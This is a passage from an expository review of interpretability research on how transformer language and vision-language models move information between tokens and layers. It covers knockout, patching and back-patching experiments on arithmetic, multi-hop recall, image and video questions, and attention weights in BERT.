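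Answer length may explain part of this. Naming a capital requires one piece of information from the prompt, but to write a summary the model has to draw on the article again for each new word. The earlier tokens are disturbed each time, so small errors can build up.

### The two-phase hypothesis

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz propose that a model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then, in its upper layers, mainly processes what it has gathered. The critical layer varies too much between tasks and models for one boundary to apply to all of them, but the general order fits other findings.

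Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, and divided the computation into four stages. In the early stages, the vectors that attention adds are long compared with those the MLPs add. Around the middle, the MLPs' vectors become relatively longer. They call the boundaries between stages fuzzy. Vector length is also only indirect evidence, since a short vector can still carry the name that determines the answer.

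Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this more directly in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems, skipping one layer at a time, but only at tokens up to a randomly chosen position. They then measured how much the computation changed at the later tokens. Skipping a layer in the upper half had almost no effect on the later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. But the upper layers mattered about as much as the lower ones for a token's own prediction.

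The upper layers at earlier tokens thus seem mostly to predict the next word at each position, and later tokens don't need that computation. This would explain why freezing is so often harmless. It doesn't show when information moves to the final token, because a vector that is ready in layer 35 can still be useful to the final token in layer 50.

### Operands and results

When asked for a country's capital, the model can retrieve the answer at the country's token and then move it to the final token. In a sum, no single operand determines the result, so the model has to combine the operands somewhere. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) investigated where this happens, mainly in GPT-J, in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*.

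They ran the model on pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers, each after two solved examples. Then they copied the output of one attention or MLP sublayer, at one token, from the first question's run into the second's. If $r$ is the first question's result and $r'$ the second's, the indirect effect of the copied output $z$ is

$$\text{IE}(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*_z(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*_z(r')}{P^*_z(r')}\right]$$

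where $P$ is the probability before the patch and $P^*_z$ the probability after it. Suppose the patch raises the probability of $r$ from 0.02 to 0.10 and lowers that of $r'$ from 0.60 to 0.30. The two fractions are 4 and 1, so the effect is 2.5.

The effect was large for first-layer MLPs at the operands, as expected, since the two prompts differ there. It was also large at the final token for attention in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20. Stolfo and colleagues suspected that attention carries the operands to the final token and that the MLPs there compute the result.

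To test this, they used pairs with different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries operands should still have an effect in such pairs, but one that carries only the result should not. When the results differed, MLPs in the upper half of GPT-J at the final token accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs, measured on a logarithmic scale. When the results were equal, their share fell to 4.4%. The distribution of attention's effect across layers hardly changed, with a peak at layer 13 in both cases. The MLP share dropped similarly in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on arithmetic.

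But the size of the drop is hard to interpret. If $r = r'$ and the patch multiplies the probability of the result by $x$, the formula above becomes $(x-1)^2/2x$, so a patch that raises the probability by 10% scores only about 0.005. If the results differ, a patch that raises one probability by 10% and lowers the other by 10% scores about 0.11. Equal results therefore shrink moderate effects much more than large ones, which could account for part of the fall from 40.2% to 4.4%. The strongest MLPs at the final token also changed from layers 19 and 20 to layers 14 to 18 while the attention peak stayed where it was, which is more telling than the size of the drop.

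The late MLPs also mattered much less in tasks that require no calculation. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt, and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact. In Pythia 2.8B, their share on three-operand questions rose from 13.5% to 24.7% after the researchers trained the model to answer about 40% of those questions correctly.

Patching whole attention outputs does not show whether information about the operands reached the final token directly or through the words in between. The early tracing experiments on facts had the same limitation.

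### Arithmetic with only direct routes

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (*All for One*, 2025) tested how much transfer between tokens a model needs for sums such as "42 + 20 - 15 =". They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B, whose 32 layers they number from 0, and with whole numbers from 0 to 100, each a single token in this model. They restricted the model in three stages.

1. **Waiting.** Up to a chosen layer, no token may learn which other numbers the prompt contains.
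2. **Transfer.** For the next few layers, the final token may read all tokens. Every other token may read only itself and the beginning-of-sequence marker.
3. **Finishing.** In the remaining layers, the final token may also read only itself and the marker.

For the waiting stage they developed context-aware mean ablation. It replaces the state of each token $t$ after $L$ layers with an average,

$$\tilde{x}_t = \mathbb{E}_{p'}\left[x_t^{L}(p')\right]$$

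taken over prompts $p'$ of the same form that have the same token in that position. For "20" in the example, the average covers many prompts with 20 as the second number and different first numbers. It preserves the information that 20 is the second number in a sum and removes any trace of 42. The average at the final token covers all combinations of numbers, so the final token begins the transfer stage with information about the type of problem but none about the operands.

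The other two stages use attention-based peeking, a form of attention knockout that blocks all edges except a chosen few.

In the restricted model, information about one number can't reach the final token through another token. Averaging removes any information about 42 from the vector at "20", and "20" can't attend to "42" afterwards. No token before the final one can hold the sum of the first two operands, either. The marker can't carry information about the numbers because its vector is the same in every prompt.

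Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B needed only layers 15 and 16 to transfer information to the final token, with no transfer in layers 0 to 14. The last 15 layers then did the remaining computation at the final token alone. The table compares the full models' accuracy with the circuit's faithfulness, which here is the percentage of the full model's correct answers that the circuit also gets right.

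| Task | Llama-3-8B, accuracy | Circuit, faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Circuit, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| A + B − C | 93.2 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 97.4 |
| A − B + C | 29.6 | 31.2 | 97.7 | 96.7 |
| A − B − C | 74.8 | 99.5 | 95.6 | 98.3 |
| A + B | 96.2 | 85.4 | 95.3 | 77.1 |
| A − B | 89.9 | 98.7 | 51.8 | 88.9 |
| A × B | 93.7 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 50.3 |
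| A ÷ B | 96.6 | 88.7 | 81.4 | 77.9 |

Surprisingly, the circuit does better when adding three numbers than when adding two. The researchers found it using prompts of the form A + B + C, with spaces around the operators, but the two-number prompts had no spaces. The format probably matters, because the circuit reproduced all of Llama-3-8B's correct answers when the prompt was "The sum of A and B is".

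### Does the full model work this way?

The circuit shows that two layers of direct reading can be enough. The unrestricted model might still depend on other routes, so Mamidanna and colleagues also blocked the final token's attention to all other tokens except the marker in the full Llama-3-8B, one layer at a time. Blocking it in layer 15 greatly reduced performance on every task, and blocking it in layer 16 reduced performance on all but two. In GPT-2, by contrast, Geva and colleagues usually had to block attention in several consecutive layers to reduce performance much.

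The full model kept 98.8% accuracy on A + B + C after the researchers removed 59 of the 64 heads in these two layers. Three of the five remaining heads each attend mainly to a different operand.

Csordás and colleagues found some independent support in Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced one token's state in one layer with an average and checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic example, every operand mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly at all after that. If the model had added two numbers first and the third later, the third should have mattered for longer.

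The older models fit the circuit less well. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J needed seven or eight transfer layers, starting at layer 9, and their circuits reproduced only 44% to 79% of correct answers on problems with two numbers. GPT-J's transfer layers, 9 to 16, overlap with the range where Stolfo and colleagues found the largest attention effects.

The transfer of the particular numbers can wait until layer 15, but early attention still matters. The researchers tried four simpler replacements, such as copying the original embeddings or letting each token read only itself and the marker, and the circuit got nothing right with any of them. The averages seem to supply information about the type of problem, which attention has to gather in a normal run.

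The circuit fails when the numbers are part of a story or a program. For prompts like "John has 5 cookies. Jane has 3 cookies. Together they have", Llama-3-8B was right 99.8% of the time, but the circuit reproduced only 0.5% of those answers. On short Python programs it reproduced at most 2%. Presumably these prompts require earlier tokens to exchange information, for example to connect each number with its owner or variable.

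### Why skipping attention may ruin sums

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tested arithmetic, with a seemingly opposite result. They gave Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, 110 sums of two single-digit numbers and 1,210 sums of three. It normally solved about 80% of the two-number sums and 50% of the three-number sums. Freezing the earlier tokens from layer 16 did no harm, but noise was harmless only in the top 10% of layers. Skipping attention left the model at chance in all cases. They suggest that every token in a sum is critical, which might make attention necessary all the way to the top layer.

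In Llama-3-8B, however, the final token can finish a sum without reading any operand in the last 15 layers. One difference between the experiments that might explain the conflict is that peeking still lets the final token attend to the first token and to itself, while skipping attention removes both connections.

The edge to the first token is the obvious candidate because Mamidanna and colleagues found that removing it did severe damage, but their result doesn't carry over easily. Masking the first token in the finishing stage would shift all the attention weight to the final token, so heads that had been adding almost nothing would add a full-sized vector. Skipping attention sets a head's output to zero, which should be close to normal for a head that mostly attends to the first token.

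The noise results also count against this explanation. Noise in the top 10% of layers overwrites the first token along with the others, yet it does little harm to Llemma's performance. Skipping attention in the same layers does harm it, so the model must be losing something besides what the first token holds.

The final token's edge to itself is a better candidate. A head that reads its own token moves nothing between tokens, but it still transforms the vector with its value-output map and adds the result. In the circuit for Llama-3-8B, one head in layer 26 and one in layer 28 consistently rank the right answer among their top three words. At that depth they can read only the marker and the final token, so the answer must come from the final token's own state. Skipping attention would remove these contributions.

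This explanation is an inference from comparing the two designs. Mamidanna and colleagues don't report a test that removes only the final token's edge to itself, and the two heads may not be necessary, since MLPs in earlier layers already favour the answer. The models could also differ. Llemma may keep attending to the operands until late layers, which would explain why noise still hurts it there. A researcher could test these explanations by blocking only Llemma's edges to the operands in the upper half of the layers, and then only the final token's edge to itself.

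### A question with a hidden step

To complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has to work out that John Lennon performed the song and then that he was married to Yoko Ono. The name it needs for the second step isn't in the prompt, unlike the numbers in a sum. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such two-hop questions in six LLaMA and Pythia models. They call the middle entity, here Lennon, the bridge entity.

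They wrote 82,020 questions from Wikidata and dropped those that a model could answer without the song's title or without the words "performer of". They then compared the questions a model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it knew both facts separately.

They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into another prompt, to see which entity the vector encodes. That prompt contains short descriptions of a country, an actor and a company, so the model then describes whatever the inserted vector encodes. The table gives the average layer at which the right name first appeared, for questions the models answered correctly.

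| Model | Layers | Lennon at "Imagine" | Lennon at the final token | Ono at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appears at the end of the first step well before the answer appears at the final token. Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers identify the bridge entity (Lennon, for example) at the end of the first step ("Imagine"), middle layers carry this information to the final token, and later layers look up the answer (his wife) there.

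The table doesn't fully support the last part. In three of the models, the answer appears at the final token before the bridge entity does, on average. The order in a single run may be different, because Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the final token in only 34% to 75% of cases, so the averages cover different questions. The final token might also receive information about Lennon in a form that doesn't produce his name.

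To test for a transfer between the two positions, Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the final token to "Imagine" in windows of seven layers, and looked for the bridge entity at the final token with Patchscopes and projections. At least one of these methods detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. These combined figures don't show how often the block alone changed the answer.

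In all six models, when the answer was correct, MLPs at the final token ranked the predicted word first more often than attention did. Geva and colleagues had found the reverse for single facts in GPT-2 and GPT-J. The difference makes sense if the final token receives Lennon and its MLPs then supply the answer, much as in the subject-passing account of recall.

### Arriving too late

This account suggests why models fail on two-hop questions even though they have stored both facts. Suppose that a model can retrieve information about marriages only in layers 5 to 15. If the information that the person is Lennon reaches the final token in layer 10, layers 11 to 15 can still look up his wife. If it arrives in layer 18, the layers that could have retrieved "Yoko Ono" have already run.

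The timing data fit this best in LLaMA 3 8B, where the bridge entity appeared at layer 8.9 on average in correct answers and at layer 11.9 in failures. The gap was smaller in the other models, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in correct answers.

Biran and colleagues also report that in failed questions the transfer to the final token tends to happen earlier, perhaps before the bridge entity is ready. But they used a weaker criterion for failures, which could by itself make the first critical layer look earlier. For correct answers, a layer counted as critical if blocking the transfer there made the answer wrong, whereas for failures any change in the generated text was enough.

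They tested the explanation more directly with back-patching, which gives a vector a second pass through layers that it has already left.

1. Run the question and store the vector at one token after a later layer.
2. Run the same question again and insert this vector at the same token in an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue normally and check its answer.

They did this at the end of the first step ("Imagine") and, separately, at the final token. Back-patching at one of these tokens corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model. In LLaMA 3 8B, it corrected 38.8% at "Imagine" and 47.2% at the final token. All four LLaMA models improved more from back-patching at the final token, which suggests that the second lookup fails more often than the first.

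These percentages are an upper limit on what the method could achieve in practice, because a question counted as corrected if any combination of source and target layer produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations, so some corrections may be luck. A fair baseline would make the same number of arbitrary changes to the same vector. Questions that were already correct stayed at 100% because they too needed only one combination that gave the right answer. Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

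### More than two steps

If models always resolve steps in order, longer chains should need more layers. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. They also used Patchscopes, and analysed questions where a model got the full answer and every step right. The table shows the average layer at which each name first appeared.

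| Steps | Llama 3 8B, first bridge entity at the subject | Llama 3 8B, answer at the final token | GPT-J, first bridge entity at the subject | GPT-J, answer at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

The order that Biran and colleagues found holds for two-step questions. With four steps, the answer appears at Llama's final token around layer 4, before the first bridge entity appears at the subject. GPT-J doesn't show this reversal, but it answered only 42 four-step questions correctly, so its four-step result is uncertain.

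Liu and colleagues propose that the final token can recall likely answers from the context before the model has worked through the chain. They compare this to intuition. In a simpler version of the idea, the last relation in a question, such as "official language", already narrows the answer to a few common candidates. Liu and colleagues didn't select their questions in a way that rules out such guesses, whereas Biran and colleagues tried to filter them out.

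An early answer may also have little influence. When Liu and colleagues replaced early states with those from a run with a noisy subject, the last few tokens mattered more than the subject in GPT-J, and the difference grew in longer chains. In Llama 3 8B, those tokens mattered much less than the subject. Llama 3 8B, which shows the clearest reversal, therefore seems to depend less on its early guess, and the order in which names become readable is a poor guide to the order in which the model uses them.

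Csordás and colleagues approached the question without decoding any names. They calculated a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

where $e_l$ measures how much skipping layer $l$ at earlier tokens changes the computation at later ones. The score rises if a model relies more on its upper layers. With 20 questions for each number of steps, it didn't rise for longer chains, and it didn't rise for harder maths problems either. They take this as evidence that the models don't build up an answer from intermediate results. But the score counts only what earlier tokens contribute to later ones, so it would miss extra layers that the final token uses for its own prediction, which is where Biran and colleagues place the second lookup.

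## Questions about images: direct and text-mediated routes

A vision-language model cuts an image into small square patches. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns these patches into vectors of the same size as word embeddings. The language model processes these vectors, called image tokens, in one sequence with the tokens of the question, which usually come after them.

When the image comes before the question, the causal mask lets the question tokens attend to the image tokens but not the reverse. Information about the image can therefore reach the final token from the image tokens (the direct route) or through the question tokens (the text-mediated route). Earlier knockout studies disagreed about which route models use. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, argue that the disagreement comes partly from the method,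 because information can take the other route when a researcher blocks one.

### Letting the image and the question disagree

Their main model was Qwen3-VL-4B, and they used three tasks. Recognition questions are about what an object is, relations questions are about where one object is relative to another, and localization questions are about where an object is in the image. Each task had 400 simple drawings of coloured shapes and a set of natural images, mostly photographs.

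Salazar and colleagues tested which route a model normally relies on by pairing images for which the same question has different answers. They ran the model on the first image but replaced the states of all question tokens, in every layer, with states from the run on the second image. The image tokens then supported the first image's answer, while the question tokens supported the second's. The table shows how often the model predicted the second image's answer.

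| Task | Drawings | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0% | 3.3% |
| Relations | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Localization | 0% | 89.9% |

The model seems to use the direct route to name an object and the text-mediated route to relate two objects. For localization, the route depends on the images. Salazar and colleagues suggest that, because a photograph often contains several objects, the model has to find the right one before it can say where it is. Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted recognition towards the text-mediated route, but rewording the question did not change the route. The 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model showed the same overall pattern.

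This test shows which source wins when the two conflict. In a normal run they agree, and the losing source may still contribute something.

### Removing the image but keeping the question tokens

Salazar and colleagues used a second test, corrupted patching, to check whether the question tokens hold enough information by themselves. They replaced the image with random noise and inserted the question tokens' states from a run with the real image, again in every layer. Information about the real image could then reach the final token only through the question tokens.

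The model still chose the right answer for every drawing. For natural images, among questions it had answered correctly with the real image, it was right on 81.9% of recognition questions, 94.9% of relation questions and 95.8% of localization questions. Using a black image instead of noise raised recognition accuracy to 91.7%, so the noise itself probably caused some of the errors. The question tokens therefore hold an object's identity, even though the model normally seems to take it from the image tokens.

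Accuracy here means that the right word scored higher than the other allowed answers. The restoration score is stricter. If $P_{\text{noise}}$, $P_{\text{clean}}$ and $P_{\text{patched}}$ are the probabilities of the right answer in the three runs, the score is

$$\text{RS} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{noise}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noise}}}$$

Suppose the probability of "left" is 0.01 with noise, 0.91 with the real image and 0.10 after patching. The restoration score is then only 0.1, although "left" may still beat "right", "top" and "bottom". Something similar happened for localization in the drawings, where accuracy was 100% but the restoration score was 0.08. In 399 of 400 cases, the model's top word was "center", which wasn't an allowed answer.

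### Blocking each route

Finally, Salazar and colleagues used attention knockout in all layers to block the direct route, the first link of the text-mediated route (question tokens attending to the image) or its second link (the final token attending to the question). The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Accuracy before | Direct route blocked | First text link blocked | Second text link blocked |
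|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawings | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relations, drawings | 100.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Localization, drawings | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, natural | 97.9 | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, natural | 85.1 | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization, natural | 55.7 | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

According to the first test, recognition normally relies on the direct route, yet blocking that route doesn't impair recognition. The knockouts alone show that the final token doesn't need to attend to the image, but they don't show whether it normally does.

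However, accuracy is a coarse measure. A block can greatly reduce the probability of the answer and still leave accuracy at 100%, as long as no other word becomes more likely.

Some results also differ from the averages. On one set of rendered scenes, blocking the direct route lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score on relations by 9.6 points. In the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking the first text link reduced recognition of drawn shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as without an image, while blocking the direct route lowered it by only 0.5 points. The LLaVA result is hard to reconcile with the direct route being enough for recognition, although the patching test gave similar results for LLaVA and Qwen. Blocking the first text link may have damaged LLaVA's question tokens more generally.

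### Why a harmless block proves little

Salazar and colleagues call the switch to the other route rerouting. Because of the causal mask, blocking the final token's edges can't affect any earlier token, so the question tokens hold the same information as in a normal run. Only the final token changes. It gives more weight to the tokens it can still attend to, and so depends on information that was already at the question tokens. This resembles self-repair by backup heads in text models, except that the backup is at other tokens and makes up for nearly the whole loss.

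Suppose a model answers 100% of questions correctly with the image and 25% without it. The columns describe three ways the model might work, to illustrate what different blocks can reveal.

| Blocked | Only the direct route carries the answer | Either route is enough | A third route is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct route | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Text-mediated route | 100% | 100% | 100% |
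| Both | 25% | 25% | 100% |

Blocking the text-mediated route is harmless in all three cases, so we can't tell from this result whether the model uses that route. If blocking the direct route is also harmless, the first case is ruled out. Telling the other two apart requires blocking both routes together. Even with all four results, we can't tell how much information the model gets through each route when both are open, which is why Salazar and colleagues combine knockouts with patching.

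The researchers blocked one set of edges at a time, and information may have taken a third route. Chat models add special tokens to the prompt, such as markers for the end of the user's turn. Some of these stand between the question and the final token and can attend to both the image and the question. The researchers never blocked or patched these tokens, which they mention as a possible reason why blocking the second text link had so little effect. The same tokens could also explain why blocking the direct route was sometimes harmless.

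### Both routes blocked at once

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* reports the missing combination in Qwen3-VL-8B, but for a different task. The image is a strip of four panels, each showing a shape with a letter inside. The prompt asks for the letter inside one of the shapes, such as the star, and ends with "Answer:", so the final token is the colon.

At the word "star", called the shape token, the model uses the image to work out which panel contains the star. At the colon, the model needs this location before it can read the letter. A question mark, several special tokens and the word "Answer" come between the shape token and the colon, and any of them could pass the location on. The researchers blocked attention to the shape token and counted how many of the model's correct answers stayed correct.

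| Tokens that can't read the shape token | Answers kept |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Only the colon | 99.7% |
| Only the tokens in between | 90.6% |
| The colon and the tokens in between | 25.3% |

Blocking both routes lowers accuracy by 74.7 points, far more than the sum of the two separate losses (0.3 + 9.4 = 9.7 points), and leaves the model about as accurate as if it picked one of the four panels at random. The location therefore reaches the colon both directly and through the tokens in between, and either route alone is nearly enough.

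As a control, the researchers stopped the same later tokens from reading the word just before the shape token. The model kept 99.9% of its answers, so the damage doesn't come from just removing one edge from each of these tokens. The control isn't perfectly matched, because the later tokens may already give that word less attention than they give the shape token.

Another result shows that the 99.7% could be misleading. The study identified 16 "relay heads" that bring the location to the colon. When these heads received the shape token's values from a run about a different panel, with everything else unchanged, the answer moved to that panel in 47.3% of cases. The same swap moved it in 9.9% of cases at the question mark and in at most 0.2% at any other token. The heads therefore take much of the location directly from the shape token, even though cutting that edge has almost no effect on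 the answers. Blocking the relay heads from all the text, which closes both the direct edge and the last link of the relayed route, left only 7.8% of answers correct, compared with 99.8% when random heads from the same layers were blocked.

The letter can also reach the colon in two ways, directly from the image or through the tokens in between. 98.5% of answers survived when every head at the colon was blocked from the image, and 96.4% survived when the tokens in between were blocked from it instead. When those tokens and only the 32 most important image-reading heads at the colon were blocked together, 2.6% of answers survived.

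To check whether other heads at the colon take over when those 32 can't attend to the image, the researchers searched all 1,152 heads in the model again. No set of heads moved the answer to another panel in more than 5.6% of cases. The tokens in between already hold a copy of the letter, and this copy serves as the backup. Since most of these are special tokens, the result makes it more plausible that such tokens carried information in the experiments of Salazar and colleagues.

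### When blocking attention repairs an answer

A knockout that corrects wrong answers is harder to dismiss as general damage than one that causes errors. *Back to the Question* tested this by adding five irrelevant images to questions about a single image. Accuracy fell by an average of 13.3 points across three models and five benchmarks. Black images of the same size lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, so most of the loss came from the extra images' content. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B which image to use recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost.

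The researchers then blocked attention in layers 9 to 17 of this model. They counted how many of 2,323 answers that the extra images had made wrong became correct, and how many of 4,118 answers that had stayed correct became wrong. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose it in every rotation of the options, so corrections were unlikely to be lucky guesses.

| Blocked connection | Spoiled answers repaired | Correct answers damaged |
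|---|---|---|
| Text tokens read the irrelevant images | 47% | 5% |
| Final token reads the irrelevant images | 3% | 2% |
| All tokens read the irrelevant images | 56% | 5% |
| Image tokens read anything before their own image | 10% | 57% |

Irrelevant images evidently do much of their harm through the text tokens. Blocking only the final token's attention to the images repaired 3% of the spoiled answers, but that direct attention could still be harmful, because the text tokens could supply the same misleading information when it is blocked. Blocking the text tokens' attention to the images in all 28 layers repaired 57%, so the nine middle layers account for most of the effect.

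Blocking the irrelevant images also increases the attention weights on the remaining tokens, including those of the relevant image. This increase probably explains little of the 47%. About 10% to 15% of the question tokens' attention goes to images, and when five irrelevant images are present, they receive 61% to 77% of that share. Blocking them would therefore raise the other weights by roughly 6% to 13% on average, though the change could be much larger in particular heads.

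The mask in the last row prevents images from attending to one another but still lets the text attend to all of them. It also prevents image tokens from attending to the start of the prompt, where the attention sink usually is, which may be one reason it damages so many correct answers.

### Questions about video

With video, the model also has to connect events in different frames. Kim, Kim and Han (2025) traced this process in *Map the Flow*, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT model that they had trained further on video. The model received eight frames of 144 tokens each, followed by a multiple-choice question.

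The researchers blocked attention in windows of nine layers and measured the change in the answer's probability to find the layers where each connection mattered.

| Connection | Layers |
|---|---|
| Frames read earlier frames | 6 to 15 |
| Question and options read the video | 6 to 20 |
| Final token reads the question and options | 16 to 25 |

The first connection is specific to video. When Kim and colleagues blocked attention from video frames to earlier frames in layers 1 to 16, accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly fell by 18.0% for the order of scenes, 44.8% for the direction of movement and 60.8% for counting moving objects. In one case, the model answered that a sphere moved left instead of right.

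The final token took most of its information from the words of the correct option, such as "Take off jacket", and little directly from the rest of the question. For questions about actions and scenes, information mainly went straight from the video to the option. For questions about moving objects, it went first to the question, which names the object, and then to the option.

To test whether these connections are enough, the researchers removed all others, including every direct edge from the final token to the video, which left 42% of the attention edges. Accuracy on the benchmark TVBench barely changed, from 51.5% to 51.2%, whereas keeping a random 42% reduced it to 40.1%. Random blocking is a weak comparison, since it can break every route at once. The result also doesn't show that the final token gets no information directly from the video in a normal run, because the text-mediated route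 may again be making up for the loss of the direct one.

The direct route matters more when the prompt lists no options. Kim and colleagues found that, for open-ended questions, the final token combined information from the video and the question in the middle layers. As the answer grew longer, the model relied less on direct attention to the video and more on verbs it had already written, such as "swings". The greater role of the direct route in open-ended questions agrees with the finding that listing the possible answers moves recognition in still images towards the text-mediated route.

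### Should the final token attend more to the image?

The final token usually gives images little attention. *Back to the Question* reports that in its tests of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image never received more than 13% of the final token's attention in any layer. Some researchers treat this as a fault and propose to improve answers by increasing that attention. Salazar and colleagues object that this changes only the direct route, while models answer many questions through the text-mediated one. They suggest working on how information moves from the image to the question, or from the question to the final token, but don't test either.

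Their knockouts support the objection only in part. If removing all direct attention does no harm, low attention is unlikely to be the main cause of errors on those tasks. But more attention to the right part of the image could supply information missing from the question tokens, and a knockout can't test that. The benefit is most plausible for open-ended recognition, where the answer normally depends on the direct route. For questions about relations, boosting attention to the image could even do harm, because it takes some attention away from the question tokens that hold the answer.

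Errors can also arise before the final token reads anything. When the video model confused opposite actions, Kim and colleagues found that the wrong answer travelled from the video through the text much as right answers do. They attribute the error to earlier processing of the frames. In LLaVA models, according to *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), stopping all later tokens from attending to an object's image tokens hurt performance when done in early to middle layers but had little effect in late ones.

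Other methods change what information text tokens receive from the image. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) stops text tokens from attending to selected image tokens but lets other image tokens still attend to them. *Back to the Question* trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give the same answers with and without irrelevant images. With five irrelevant images, this training raised accuracy from 51.4% to 67.0% and shifted the question tokens' attention towards the relevant image. Ordinary training on the same examples shifted attention similarly and raised accuracy to 64.1%, so most of the gain came from training on examples with irrelevant images.

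Direct access to the image can matter for longer when the model reasons in writing. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects of a given colour. Blocking access to the image during the answer had no measurable effect when the model answered at once, but lowered accuracy when it reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, a block that began after 32 generated tokens still caused about two thirds of the full loss, but one that began after 64 caused little.

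Listing the objects' colours in the prompt removed the loss, but a description of similar length about something else did not. Osaka and colleagues conclude that the model needs the image until the text contains the facts required to answer the question. More attention to the image might therefore help early in a written chain of reasoning, even when it would not help with a one-word answer.

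## Tracing routes from a single run

In the experiments so far, researchers changed something inside a model and measured the effect on the answer. Such experiments need many runs and often a carefully matched second prompt, and rerouting or self-repair can hide a route that the model normally uses. Other methods trace routes using the vectors the model computes in a single, unmodified run. They need much less computation, and they don't trigger rerouting or self-repair because they remove nothing. But they only show what moved, not whether the prediction depended on it, so researchers still have to check the results against interventions.

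### Why attention weights mislead

The simplest map of these routes is the set of attention weights, but a large weight on a short vector adds very little to the attention output. Kobayashi and colleagues measured how often this happens in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions and fills in masked words. They ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and recorded each token's attention weight and the length of its vector after the value-output transformation.

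The marker that separates paragraphs received very large weights but contributed little. Its vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and near zero for ordinary tokens. This would explain why earlier researchers could change the weights on the separator without affecting BERT's predictions. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones (a correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), although their weights were similar. BERT therefore gives common words less influence than rare ones, a difference that can't be seen from the weights alone.

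For ordinary tokens, the correction is usually modest, since the length typically varies by about 22% around a head's average. Measuring the length is still only descriptive, so a stricter test is to change the weights and see whether the model does better or worse.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tried this with function words, among which they include articles, prepositions and punctuation. If these tokens relay earlier text, more attention to them might help a model use its context. The researchers added a constant to every function word's attention score before the softmax, in all heads and layers. The largest constant raised attention to function words five tokens back by 16% to 24%.

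The models' use of context hardly improved. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant benefit. OPT-1.3B gained 1.6 points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, though this result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of what their vectors hold, not because of how much attention they receive.

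The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The researchers confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern longer distances. They report a change in "degradation", but their formula compares attention weights at different distances, so it is unclear how directly the results measure retrieval.

In a separate retrieval test, a model had to rank the right name above three others mentioned in the prompt. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention fades less in OPT, so this comparison is consistent with fading attention limiting retrieval, although Dangal and Shakya present it as evidence against that. The results within each model support their claim better. OPT's success rate rose from 36.0% at 10 tokens to 84.0% at 80, while its average attention fell steeply. This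 evidence is also limited, because changing the distance changed the spacing between the facts.

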